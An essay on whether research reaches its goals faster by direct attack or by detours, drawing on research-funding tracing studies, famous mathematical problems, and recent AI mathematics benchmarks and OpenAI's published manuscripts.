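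Protein structure prediction followed the opposite pattern. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960, Christian Anfinsen found that a small protein he had unfolded would refold correctly on its own. This implied that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape, so it should be possible to calculate the shape from the sequence. One obvious method was to simulate the folding by calculating the forces between the atoms and moving each atom a tiny step at a time. Each step has to be about a millionth of a billionth of a second long, so simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second takes around a trillion steps. By 2011, a purpose-built supercomputer had simulated the folding of a dozen small, fast-folding proteins, but most proteins were still far beyond what computers could simulate.

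DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020 with a system called AlphaFold 2. In a biennial competition to predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, it had a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of an experiment. DeepMind attacked the problem directly, but it relied on a great deal of work with other aims. The team trained the system on about 170,000 structures from a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971, mostly to understand particular proteins. The system also used the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so the sequences contain clues to the shape. The neural network relied on methods that other researchers had developed for tasks such as translation.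 AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape but not how the chain gets there, which the physicists also wanted to know.

Finding longitude at sea had two direct solutions, one of which was an accurate clock. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so sailors can calculate their longitude if they know the local time, which they can get from the sun, and the time at their home port. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method accurate to half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. Half a degree corresponds to two minutes of time, so on a six-week voyage a clock could gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day. John Harrison, who had trained as a carpenter, spent decades building clocks that could do this on a moving ship. On a trial voyage to Jamaica that began in 1761, his fourth clock was off by only about five seconds after two months at sea, after correcting for its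 known daily error.

Astronomers used the Moon as the clock. It moves past the stars by roughly its own width every hour, so a navigator can measure its distance from a star and look up the time in a table. The tables must be very accurate, because an error of a sixtieth of a degree in the Moon's position puts the longitude wrong by nearly half a degree. Tobias Mayer in Göttingen produced accurate enough tables in the 1750s, and from 1767 Nevil Maskelyne published them in a form that sailors could use. An earlier version of this approach, which used the moons of Jupiter, never worked well at sea. But while Ole Rømer was timing those moons in Paris in the 1670s as part of the work on longitude, he noticed that their eclipses came late when Jupiter was far away, and concluded that light takes time to travel.

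Whether each of these advances seems to have come from work aimed elsewhere depends on how far back one traces it. Tracing AlphaFold 2 back five years leads mostly to people trying to predict protein structures, while tracing it back fifty years leads to crystallographers who wanted to know the shape of haemoglobin.

### Weapons traced back to 1945

The US Defense Department spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and wanted to know what it had got for the money. Colonel Raymond Isenson of the US Army directed a study to find out, and reported on it in *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering.

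Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other equipment, including the Polaris missile, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. In each one they looked for science or technology that its predecessor had lacked. They asked the designers where each new component or idea had come from, then asked the people the designers named, and so on until they reached its originator. They counted each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, as one "event". The teams documented 710 events, and Isenson thought a more exhaustive search might have found two to three times as many.

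Only 9 per cent of the events were research in science, and the rest were in technology. A specific weapon requirement was the objective in 61 per cent of them. In about 85 per cent, somebody had presented the problem to the people who solved it. Isenson called basic research directed if it started from a stated problem and ended with a report to whoever raised it, and undirected if it started from an observation and ended with a report to other scientists. He found very little evidence that recent undirected research had improved any of the weapons.

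The teams counted only "recent" events, meaning those after the Second World War, and several of the systems were finished by about 1960. By Isenson's own figures, directed basic research took a median of nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. An idea from 1946 that needed 20 years could not have reached the first Polaris missile, which the navy introduced in 1960. So the dates excluded much of the undirected research that might have mattered. Comparing each weapon with its predecessor excluded more, because the teams didn't count any science that both systems used.

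Isenson knew this, and wrote that if one counted how often engineers had used Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in these systems, the total would far exceed the 710 events. He also thought it unlikely that people with no knowledge of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. He judged basic research comparatively valuable wherever it contributed to a weapon, but the count gave a breakthrough in electronics the same weight as a better manufacturing technique. He credited undirected research, too, with training the scientists and engineers who did the directed work and with producing instruments they later used.

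The Defense Department had its own interest in the result, because the study was meant partly to test the claim that the department could cut its research budget and rely on work that NASA and the National Science Foundation paid for. The teams found that the department had itself funded more than 85 per cent of the new science and technology in its weapons, which helped it answer that claim but was less convenient for university scientists. The news article *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reports that federal research officials denied that the study had any direct bearing on the usefulness of basic research in general. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, report that contract research nevertheless came into fashion in the United States, and quote President Lyndon Johnson, who said in 1966 that a great deal of basic research had been done and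 that it was time to "zero in on the targets".

Two of Isenson's less famous findings are more relevant to advice for researchers. He identified four areas of science that many of the weapons relied on: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most research in these areas was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it were acutely aware of the problems that designers faced. John Wentworth gives similar advice when he tells newcomers to keep the hard part of alignment in view. Isenson also found that a significant number of important scientific contributions had not come from the recognised experts of the day. In the cases he examined, the researcher had disagreed with his peers about the merit of an approach, left the group and found new funding. Isenson concluded that every field needs more than one source of money.

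### Five innovations and a longer window

The National Science Foundation, which mainly funds basic research, soon had its own tracing study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) charted the history of the key events behind five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials for computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (in which chemists trap reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them). It sorted the events, some of which went back to the 1850s, into nonmission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. About 70 per cent of the events were nonmission research.

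The charts also show when the research happened:

| Years before the innovation | Share of nonmission events that had already happened | Share of mission-oriented events that had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

By these figures, the time window explains much of the disagreement with Hindsight, but not all of it. Of every 100 events, 70 were nonmission. If the researchers had ignored everything more than 20 years before the innovation, they would have lost 49 of those 70 and kept 21. Even if they had kept all 30 of the other events, nonmission research would have made up 41 per cent of the total. With a ten-year window it would have been at least 26 per cent, whereas Hindsight put science of any kind at only 9 per cent.

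The choice of innovations probably explains a good part of the rest. Electron microscopes and matrix isolation are research tools, so we would expect them to come from research much more than we would expect howitzers to. The two teams also classified research differently. Isenson used "undirected" only for tasks that were not clearly part of a larger programme under a mission-oriented agency, so the work of a physicist who followed his own curiosity inside such a programme could have been classed as directed.

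So each agency paid for a study whose result suited it. Each could get that result without cheating, by choosing innovations from its own line of work and a time period that seemed natural.

Another reason to be careful with the 70 per cent is that nobody in the 1850s could have aimed at a video recorder, because nobody had thought of one. The further back one traces any invention, the more of the research must have had some other purpose, however well or badly people chose their projects. A high share of nonmission research over a century therefore shows that inventions draw on old research, but not that someone who wants a particular invention should work on something else.

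### Heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, doubted that lessons from weapons applied to medicine. With the help of experts, they chose the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine and surgery, then reviewed the literature to identify the articles they judged essential to each. In 1976 they reported in *Science* that 41 per cent of these articles were not clinically oriented when written, and that 62 per cent described basic research.

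The figure that concerns aim is the 41 per cent of articles that lacked a clinical orientation, though people usually quote the 62 per cent that were basic research. The difference between the two means that at least 21 per cent of the articles were basic research by people who had a clinical problem in mind. In the terms of the alignment debate, those researchers took an indirect route to a problem they were aiming at.

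The way later studies use the word "basic" can cause this confusion. For example, *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* (Ledley and Cleary, 2023) looks at government-funded research behind the 356 drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2019. It counts research on a drug as applied and research on the drug's target (the molecule in the body that it acts on) as basic. By this definition, a biochemist who studies a molecule only because she hopes to find a drug for it is doing basic research.

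Comroe and Dripps's conclusion was popular with people who fund laboratory science, but it has not held up well. Richard Smith, then an assistant editor of the *British Medical Journal*, reassessed the study in *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (1987). Grant, Green and Mason recount that he called it unscientific and asked for bigger and better studies. They responded 16 years later by trying to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study in the intensive care of newborn babies, but couldn't because the published method was not clear enough to follow. They concluded that the original, as reported, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

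They then tried a different method, surveying specialists to identify five of the most important advances in the field and using publication databases to classify the research behind them. Between 2 and 21 per cent of that research was basic, depending on the advance. The lag between the research and its use was about 17 years.

This is far below 62 per cent, but Grant and colleagues warn that their figures are sensitive to the search terms they used and to where one draws the line between basic and clinical research. A different branch of medicine might well give a different answer. Nonmission research in TRACES peaked 20 to 30 years before an innovation, which is further back than seventeen years, so a longer search might have found more of it.

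Grant and his co-authors had no obvious reason to play down basic research. They worked at the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, and 58 per cent of the papers that acknowledged its support in 1998 were in basic biomedical science. But the research arm of the National Health Service, which had more reason to care about what happens in hospitals, also helped pay for the study.

By then, the British government's research councils had already raised their annual spending on basic research, from £444 million in the 1991 financial year to £769 million in 1998, or from 42 to 61 per cent of their civil research budget. Grant and colleagues don't blame Comroe and Dripps for this, but they note that people often cited the 1976 study to support such increases. When Grant's team published its findings, Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reported that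 policymakers around the world had been relying on evidence they could not trust.

### Following grants forwards

All of these tracing studies started from successes, so they could not show how much undirected or directed research had produced nothing useful. Samples of solved mathematical problems have the same limitation. An alternative is to start with research grants, including the unproductive ones, and trace their results.

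Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, did this for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres, most of which deal with a disease or a part of the body. Officials may give more money to areas that already look promising, so comparing well-funded areas with poorly funded ones would be misleading. The four economists avoided this problem by making use of how the NIH decides what to fund.

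A committee of specialists in some area of science scores each application, and the institute responsible for the disease funds applications in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are much like those just below it, so which of them get funded is close to chance. For every combination of disease, scientific area and year, the economists looked at the applications within 25 places of the cut-off and expected half of them to get grants. If ten applications from one area fall in this range and seven get grants, the area has received two more than expected. The economists assumed that this extra money did not depend on how promising the area was.

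They checked this assumption in several ways. Within the range, applications that ranked higher did not produce significantly more patents, and an area that received a windfall one year was no more likely to get extra money the next.

They linked each grant to the papers that acknowledged it, then counted the private-company patents that cited those papers or closely related ones, whatever the disease and however long the patents took to appear. An extra $10 million of NIH money led to about 2.7 more patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. The estimate is rough, with a standard error about half its size, but the other methods in the paper gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Very few of these patents were for drugs that had reached late-stage trials.

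About half of the patents were for a disease other than the one the money was meant for. In the estimates based on windfalls, $10 million produced 1.4 patents in the same disease area and 2.2 in others, which add up to more than the estimated total of 2.7. A simpler regression gives 2.7 in the same area and 2.3 in others. The data don't support a more precise share than "about half", but an institute that judged its grants only by progress on its own disease would still miss a large part of what they achieved.

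Li et al. (2017), by three of the same economists, followed 365,380 grants from 1980 to 2007, nearly all that the NIH made in that period. About 31 per cent produced research that a company's patent later cited. According to the news report *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), the economists found no significant difference between basic and applied grants in how often they contributed to patents. This comes closer to a fair comparison than any of the tracing studies, because it includes the grants that led to no patent. But a patent can cite a paper without relying much on it. The NIH's reviewers had also already chosen the most promising projects of both kinds, so the result is of little use in deciding how a beginner should choose a topic.

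A patent for another disease also doesn't always mean that the research led somewhere unexpected. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a study of cell division in frog embryos, funded by the National Cancer Institute, that might also help researchers working on tissue regeneration or the disorders of old age. In their data, a patent on regenerating tissue would count as a spillover from cancer research. But the biologist who did the study may only have wanted to know how cells divide, in which case a cancer drug would have been a by-product too.

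## How do the cases look once direct successes and failed detours are counted?

Direct attacks have also solved central problems, and some carefully planned detours have never reached their target. Counting both makes the historical case for detours weaker than it looks from the famous stories. Nobody can say how much weaker, because nobody recorded the effort that went into each route.

Mathematics has no equivalent of the NIH's grant records, and people retell the story of Fermat's Last Theorem because its detour succeeded. In 1985, David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed the abc conjecture, which offered another detour to the same theorem. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a + b = c and the three numbers have no common factor, c cannot be much bigger than the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b and c. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. The primes that divide these three powers are the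 same ones that divide x, y and z, so their product is at most xyz, which is less than z³. By the conjecture, zⁿ is then not much bigger than z³, which rules out every large n. Nobody had proved the abc conjecture when Wiles finished his proof, so the usual story leaves this detour out.

Forgetting the failures can reverse a comparison. Suppose that general theory solved 40 famous problems and direct work solved 20. Theory looks twice as good. But if the theory took 100,000 researcher-years and the direct work took 10,000, a year of direct work produced five times as many solutions. Those figures are invented, and no real ones exist to put in their place. What history does offer is examples of all four outcomes:

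| | Reached the target | Has not reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Harrison's clock, AlphaFold 2, Hilbert's tenth problem, Zhang's bound on prime gaps | Lamé's proof of Fermat's theorem, Whitehead's and Stallings's proofs of the Poincaré conjecture |
| Indirect attack | Fermat's theorem through modularity, the Weil conjectures, Kadison–Singer | Kelvin's vortex atoms, the standard conjectures, geometric complexity theory |

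### Hilbert's tenth problem

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich over about twenty years proved that no such procedure exists.

Davis, an American logician, started from the halting problem, which Turing had proved unsolvable. A computer can still list the programs that halt, by running them all in turns and noting each one that stops. Logicians call such a set listable. Some listable sets can be described by a polynomial equation. For example, a is composite exactly when a = (x + 2)(y + 2) has a solution in whole numbers x and y, each zero or more. In his 1950 thesis Davis conjectured that every listable set can be described this way. If he was right, the set of halting programs has such an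 equation, and a procedure of the kind Hilbert wanted would solve the halting problem.

Davis came close at once by showing that every listable set has such a description if the description can also use the phrase "for every number up to some bound". In 1959 he and Putnam got rid of the phrase, but they had to allow unknowns as exponents, as in 2ˣ, and assume an unproved statement about primes. Robinson then proved the result without that assumption.

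Julia Robinson came to Hilbert's tenth problem from a narrower question of Alfred Tarski's, whether any polynomial equation picks out the powers of 2. By 1952 she had shown how to replace exponents with ordinary polynomials, if someone could find a polynomial equation in which one unknown grows exponentially with another. After her 1961 joint paper, only that equation was missing.

Matiyasevich found it in Leningrad in January 1970, when he was 22. He had worked on the problem as a student and given up, then returned to it after reading a new paper by Robinson. He used the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two. They grow exponentially, and neighbouring ones satisfy x² − xy − y² = ±1. But the equation doesn't give a number's position in the sequence, and Robinson's condition requires both position and size. Matiyasevich proved that if the square of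 the n-th Fibonacci number divides the m-th, then the n-th Fibonacci number divides m. For example, the fourth Fibonacci number is 3, and the first one divisible by 3² is the twelfth, 144. Its position, 12, is divisible by 3. He built the missing equation around this link between size and position.

### Zhang and the gaps between primes

Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a number with 100 digits, they are about 230 apart on average. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes are only 2 apart. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire in his late fifties, proved that infinitely many pairs are less than 70 million apart. Nobody had previously proved this for any fixed distance. The average gap reaches 70 million at numbers with about 30 million digits, and Zhang's theorem guarantees that closer pairs still occur among numbers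 of any larger size.

He worked alone, but he used tools that others had made for the same purpose. In 2005, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım took a fixed pattern, such as n, n + 2 and n + 6, and gave more weight to values of n where many members of the pattern are likely to be prime. If the weighted average number of primes in the pattern is above one, some n must give at least two. Using what they could prove about primes, they got an average just short of one.

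To complete the argument, Zhang had to show that primes spread evenly among the possible remainders for larger divisors than existing theorems covered. (With the divisor 10, for example, about a quarter of all primes leave each of the remainders 1, 3, 7 and 9.) He proved this only for divisors without large prime factors, which was enough. He extended methods from the 1980s, and one of his estimates relied on Deligne's proof of the last Weil conjecture. Before the end of 2013, James Maynard found a better way of choosing the weights, which lowered the bound to 600 without using Zhang's theorem about remainders. A group of collaborators later lowered it to 246, but this did not prove the twin prime conjecture.

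Neither success was purely direct. Zhang could use Deligne's theorem because Grothendieck and his collaborators had spent years building étale cohomology for a different problem. Davis's conjecture was, strictly speaking, a reduction, because the answer to Hilbert's tenth problem would follow from it. It still seems fair to call the work direct, since the conjecture was close to a stronger version of the problem itself, whereas Wiles had to prove something about elliptic curves. But someone else could reasonably put the problem in the other row of the table.

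### Atoms as knots

In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are rings of swirling ether, some of them knotted. Physicists then believed that the ether, an invisible fluid, filled all of space. Hermann von Helmholtz had shown in 1858 that a vortex in a frictionless fluid lasts forever, and that two linked vortex rings can never separate. This would explain why atoms are permanent and why only certain kinds exist. Each element would be a different knot or link, and its vibrations would produce the colours of light that the element gives off.

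Kelvin's friend Peter Guthrie Tait began listing the knots, which on this theory should have helped to list the elements. He sorted them by the smallest number of crossings in a flat drawing. By the end of the century he, Thomas Kirkman and Charles Little had tabulated about 250 knots with up to ten crossings. They worked by hand, with no proven method for showing that two knots are different, and one duplicate went unnoticed until 1974.

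The physics failed long before that. Kelvin could not show that the vortices were stable, and nobody derived the weights of the elements from the theory. Kelvin had given up on it by about 1890, and physicists later dropped the ether too. Chemists already had Dmitri Mendeleev's 1869 table, which arranged the elements by weight and chemical behaviour. The knot tables began a branch of topology that biologists now use to study how enzymes untangle DNA. So the work counts as a failed detour if the goal is to explain chemistry, but it had a fruitful by-product for people who study knots.

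Tait could have passed Soares's test, because he could have explained why a complete table of knots would make the hard part smaller. His explanation would have been wrong because atoms are not vortices, and he could not have discovered that by working on knots.

### P versus NP and its three barriers

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. In satisfiability, for example, the task is to find values for true-or-false variables that meet every condition on a list. Checking one assignment is easy, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ assignments. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that if satisfiability is in P, so is everything else in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody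 has proved it.

They do have proofs that three kinds of argument cannot settle the question.

Early arguments in complexity theory had one machine simulate another and then do something different. Such arguments relativize, which means they still work if every machine gets the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of some fixed type in one step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which it doesn't. An argument that works with every oracle would have to give the same answer for both, so it can't settle whether P equals NP.

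*Natural proofs.* In the 1980s researchers turned to circuits, networks of simple logic gates, and tried to show that no small circuit solves satisfiability. They proved such limits for very restricted circuits, typically by finding a property that most functions have, that functions with small circuits of the restricted kind lack, and that can be tested efficiently from a full table of a function's values. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that if such a property existed for unrestricted circuits, it would distinguish the output of the best pseudorandom generators from true randomness, and so break cryptography that nearly everyone believes is secure. This barrier depends on that belief, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP.

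Around 1990, theorists got past the first barrier with arguments that turn logical formulas into polynomials. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the oracle method to cover these arguments by giving the machines access to a polynomial version of the oracle. They found that whether P equals NP still depended on the choice of oracle, and they called this new barrier algebrization.

Failed attempts revealed the constraints, as Wentworth would expect, and a newcomer can learn from the resulting theorems which kinds of direct attack to skip.

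In 2011 Ryan Williams published a lower bound that gets round the barriers in an unusual way, by using a faster algorithm for one problem to prove that others are hard. The result concerns circuits with a fixed number of layers, which may contain gates that test whether the number of true inputs is a multiple of some fixed number, such as 6. Before Williams's result, nobody could rule out that small circuits of this kind solve every problem in NEXP, a class far larger than NP in which even checking a solution may take exponential time.

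Williams supposed that small circuits of this kind could solve every NEXP problem. Earlier work had shown that the solutions to these problems would then have short descriptions, each one a small circuit. A machine could guess the description and check it by testing whether a slightly larger circuit ever outputs "true". Trying every combination of n inputs takes 2ⁿ steps, but Williams had found a somewhat faster method for these circuits. With it, the machine could solve every problem of a certain difficulty in less time than some of them have been proven to require. This contradiction shows that the small circuits do not exist.

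The result is still a long way from P versus NP, because NEXP is much larger than NP and the circuits are much weaker than general ones. In 2018 Cody Murray and Williams proved the result for a much smaller class than NEXP, but one still larger than NP.

Geometric complexity theory, which Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began around 2001, is a longer detour. It starts with an algebraic relative of P versus NP. The determinant of a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, there is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but nobody knows one for the permanent. One can always write a permanent as a determinant, though the table may need to be bigger. Changing b to −b is enough for the two-by-two case, but a three-by-three permanent needs a seven-by-seven determinant. The conjecture is that the required size grows faster than any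 fixed power of the permanent's size.

Mulmuley and Sohoni proposed to prove this using symmetry. The polynomials made from a determinant of a given size by substituting variables and taking limits form a geometric space. If the permanent lay in that space, certain symmetry patterns that occur for the permanent would also occur for the determinant, so a pattern that occurred only for the permanent would prove that the determinant is too small. In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that patterns of this simplest sort cannot establish the conjecture. Researchers can still look for patterns that occur for both but more often for the permanent, which are harder to find. Mulmuley has suggested that the programme may need about a century, so it is too early to say whether it belongs in the failed cell.

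OpenAI recently claimed a related result, which would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this 1999 hypothesis, the time needed to solve satisfiability with three variables in each condition grows exponentially with the number of variables. Inc. Russia reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said one of its models had found an algorithm faster than this, and that two of the hypothesis's originators, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, would organise the checking with Williams. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, the company also produced a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but independent review was still to come. Even if the claim is right, P and NP may differ, because a running time can grow more slowly than exponentially and still outgrow every fixed power. Williams's method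 turns some faster algorithms into proofs of hardness, so the algorithm might even help prove that they differ.

### How long do conjectures stay open?

In 2010 *New Scientist* published an estimate that P versus NP had about a 50 per cent chance of being solved by 2024. The estimate was based on how long 18 solved mathematical problems had taken, and readers objected that it left out problems still open. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, included open conjectures by using Wikipedia's list. They could date 144 conjectures, 60 solved and 84 open. A constant 1 per cent chance of a solution each year fitted the data about as well as more complicated models, and implies an average wait of 100 years.

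From this they calculated a 41 per cent chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024, which is what a rate of 1 per cent a year gives over the 53 years from 1971. But 41 of those years had already passed without a solution when they wrote, and in their simplest model a conjecture does not become more likely to be solved as it ages. The same rate gives only about 11 per cent for the remaining 12 years.

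Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, used another list from Wikipedia. She found a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures are still open 117 years after being posed. Hisano and Sornette's average wait of 100 years corresponds to a shorter half-life, about 69 years.

Both estimates depend on which conjectures people remember. Hisano and Sornette think their list probably omits many conjectures that mathematicians solved within a few years or decades, because a conjecture usually becomes famous by resisting attack. Bergal adds that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it. These biases skew the estimates in different directions, and neither analysis can measure them. The number of mathematicians has also grown enormously, so a year of waiting in 1850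 represents far less work than a year in 2000. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960, with waits ranging from 8 to 78 years in the first four entries, but it includes only successes.

These samples can help someone guess how long a famous conjecture will stay open. They can't show whether direct or indirect attacks work better, because none of them records what the solvers were working on or how many other people tried.

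### A list with the failures included

AI systems have made it possible to record every attempt on a fixed set of problems. Terence Tao, a mathematician who has worked with several of these systems, described their results in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements of such successes "a numerator without a denominator" and try to supply the denominator by counting failures as well.

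Thomas Bloom maintains a website of more than 1,200 problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open, he chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult, which became 68 conjectures. The research organisation Epoch AI gave each of five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no human help or internet access, but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. An answer counted only if it was a complete proof or disproof that passed an automatic check in Lean.

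Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but this did not count because it cost $405. The conjecture, from 1931, was Erdős's first serious problem. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every choice of members has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. If n numbers keep doubling from 1 like this, the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that in any set of n numbers with different totals, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best examples had brought the fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra used linear algebra to show that it can be as small as one likes.

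Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which brought the total solved to 5 of the 68 problems, for more than $220,000. In the repeated attempts, Astra solved one problem all six times and another all four times, while 172 attempts on 56 other problems all failed. Overall, 14 of 192 attempts on 61 problems succeeded. That is about 7 per cent, but it is not the chance of solving a typical problem on the list, because Astra could not solve most of them. If human research is anything like this, a single success rate for "direct attack" would mean very little unless we knew which problems people had attacked.

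The scoring also favours direct attacks. A model gets no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, although Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that mathematicians would often regard such a result as the final answer on the conjecture. Under this rule, Ribet's theorem linking Fermat's Last Theorem to modularity would have earned no credit in 1986.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), where Epoch AI keeps a running list, showed 17 of the 68 problems solved as of 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI, but the number of problems OpenAI attempted is harder to establish.

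### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that most results came from one fixed procedure. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 per cent.

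Those figures imply about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems posed. This may understate what the model can do because, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only results it considered significant. The three hours may also be misleading. If the unsuccessful problems took as long as the successful ones, the total time was about 32 hours per published family.

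When OpenAI published ten results in August, one of its researchers acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems and failed, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that it did not say how many. OpenAI disclosed more in October, but it still did not identify the thousands of failures. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish them. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model generated some of the problems itself, because they doubt that anyone at the company would have thought of such specialised questions. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, a success rate over the 4,000 problems would partly measure how well the model chooses problems it can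 solve.

Only part of the work has had a strong check. About 42 per cent of the main results have a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will have errors, possibly serious ones. The group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about how to publish the results has not endorsed them.

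Even a Lean proof establishes only the statement someone wrote in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem. Leech and colleagues wrote in October that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements in the new release match the original problems.

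### Success per researcher-year

This evidence doesn't give a success rate per researcher-year for either the direct or the indirect route, which is what a newcomer choosing between them would most like to know. The lists of conjectures don't record how long researchers worked or which route they took. The Erdős experiment records every attempt, but a machine made all of them, all were direct, and none lasted more than a few days.

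Historians could not easily fill the gap, even with complete records of who worked on what. They would have to classify each piece of work without knowing how it ended, and Tait's tables show how much the classification depends on whose problem one has in mind. They would also have to divide work among the results it contributed to. Grothendieck's ten years on foundations contributed to the Weil conjectures, Fermat's Last Theorem and Zhang's original proof. Counting all ten years as work on the Weil conjectures makes the detour look very inefficient, while not counting them at all makes Wiles and Zhang look more efficient than they were.

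An experiment on AI systems would avoid some of these difficulties. Epoch AI has published the software for its Erdős problems, so a researcher could give two groups of agents the same conjecture and budget, and tell one group to prove it directly and the other to develop the surrounding theory first. But this would test only detours that take a few days, whereas the condition Robinson published in 1952 took 18 years to meet.

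## Why would a detour ever be faster than a direct attempt?

A detour can be faster if a more general statement is easier to prove than the one you want, if the obvious measure of progress leads to a dead end, or if someone already has suitable tools from another field. A community may also benefit from having some of its people work on an approach that looks worse. Whether these reasons apply depends on how much time there is and on conditions that are hard to check in advance.

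### Stronger claims that are easier to prove

In his inventor's paradox, as quoted by a commenter under *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Pólya says that the more ambitious plan may have more chances of success, provided it rests on "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present" and not on mere pretension.

Suppose we want to prove that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² is less than 2 for every n. The natural method is induction. We prove the claim for n = 1, then show that whenever it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. The first step is easy, because 1 is less than 2. But the second step fails, because we know only that the total so far is below 2, not how far below, so the next term might take it past 2.

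Now try to prove more, namely that the total after n terms is at most 2 − 1/n. For n = 1 this is true, because the total and the bound are both 1. The next term is 1/(n + 1)², which is less than 1/(n(n + 1)), and

1/(n(n + 1)) = 1/n − 1/(n + 1)

So the new total is at most (2 − 1/n) + (1/n − 1/(n + 1)), which equals 2 − 1/(n + 1). This is the claim for n + 1, so the induction works. With the stronger claim, we have to prove more at each step, but we can also assume more.

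The stronger claim that the total stays below 1.7 is also true, since the total never reaches 1.65, but induction fails on it for the same reason as before. Someone has to guess that the useful bound is 2 − 1/n. The same commenter also quotes David Hilbert, who gave almost the opposite advice from Pólya and recommended looking for a special case that contains "all the germs of generality".

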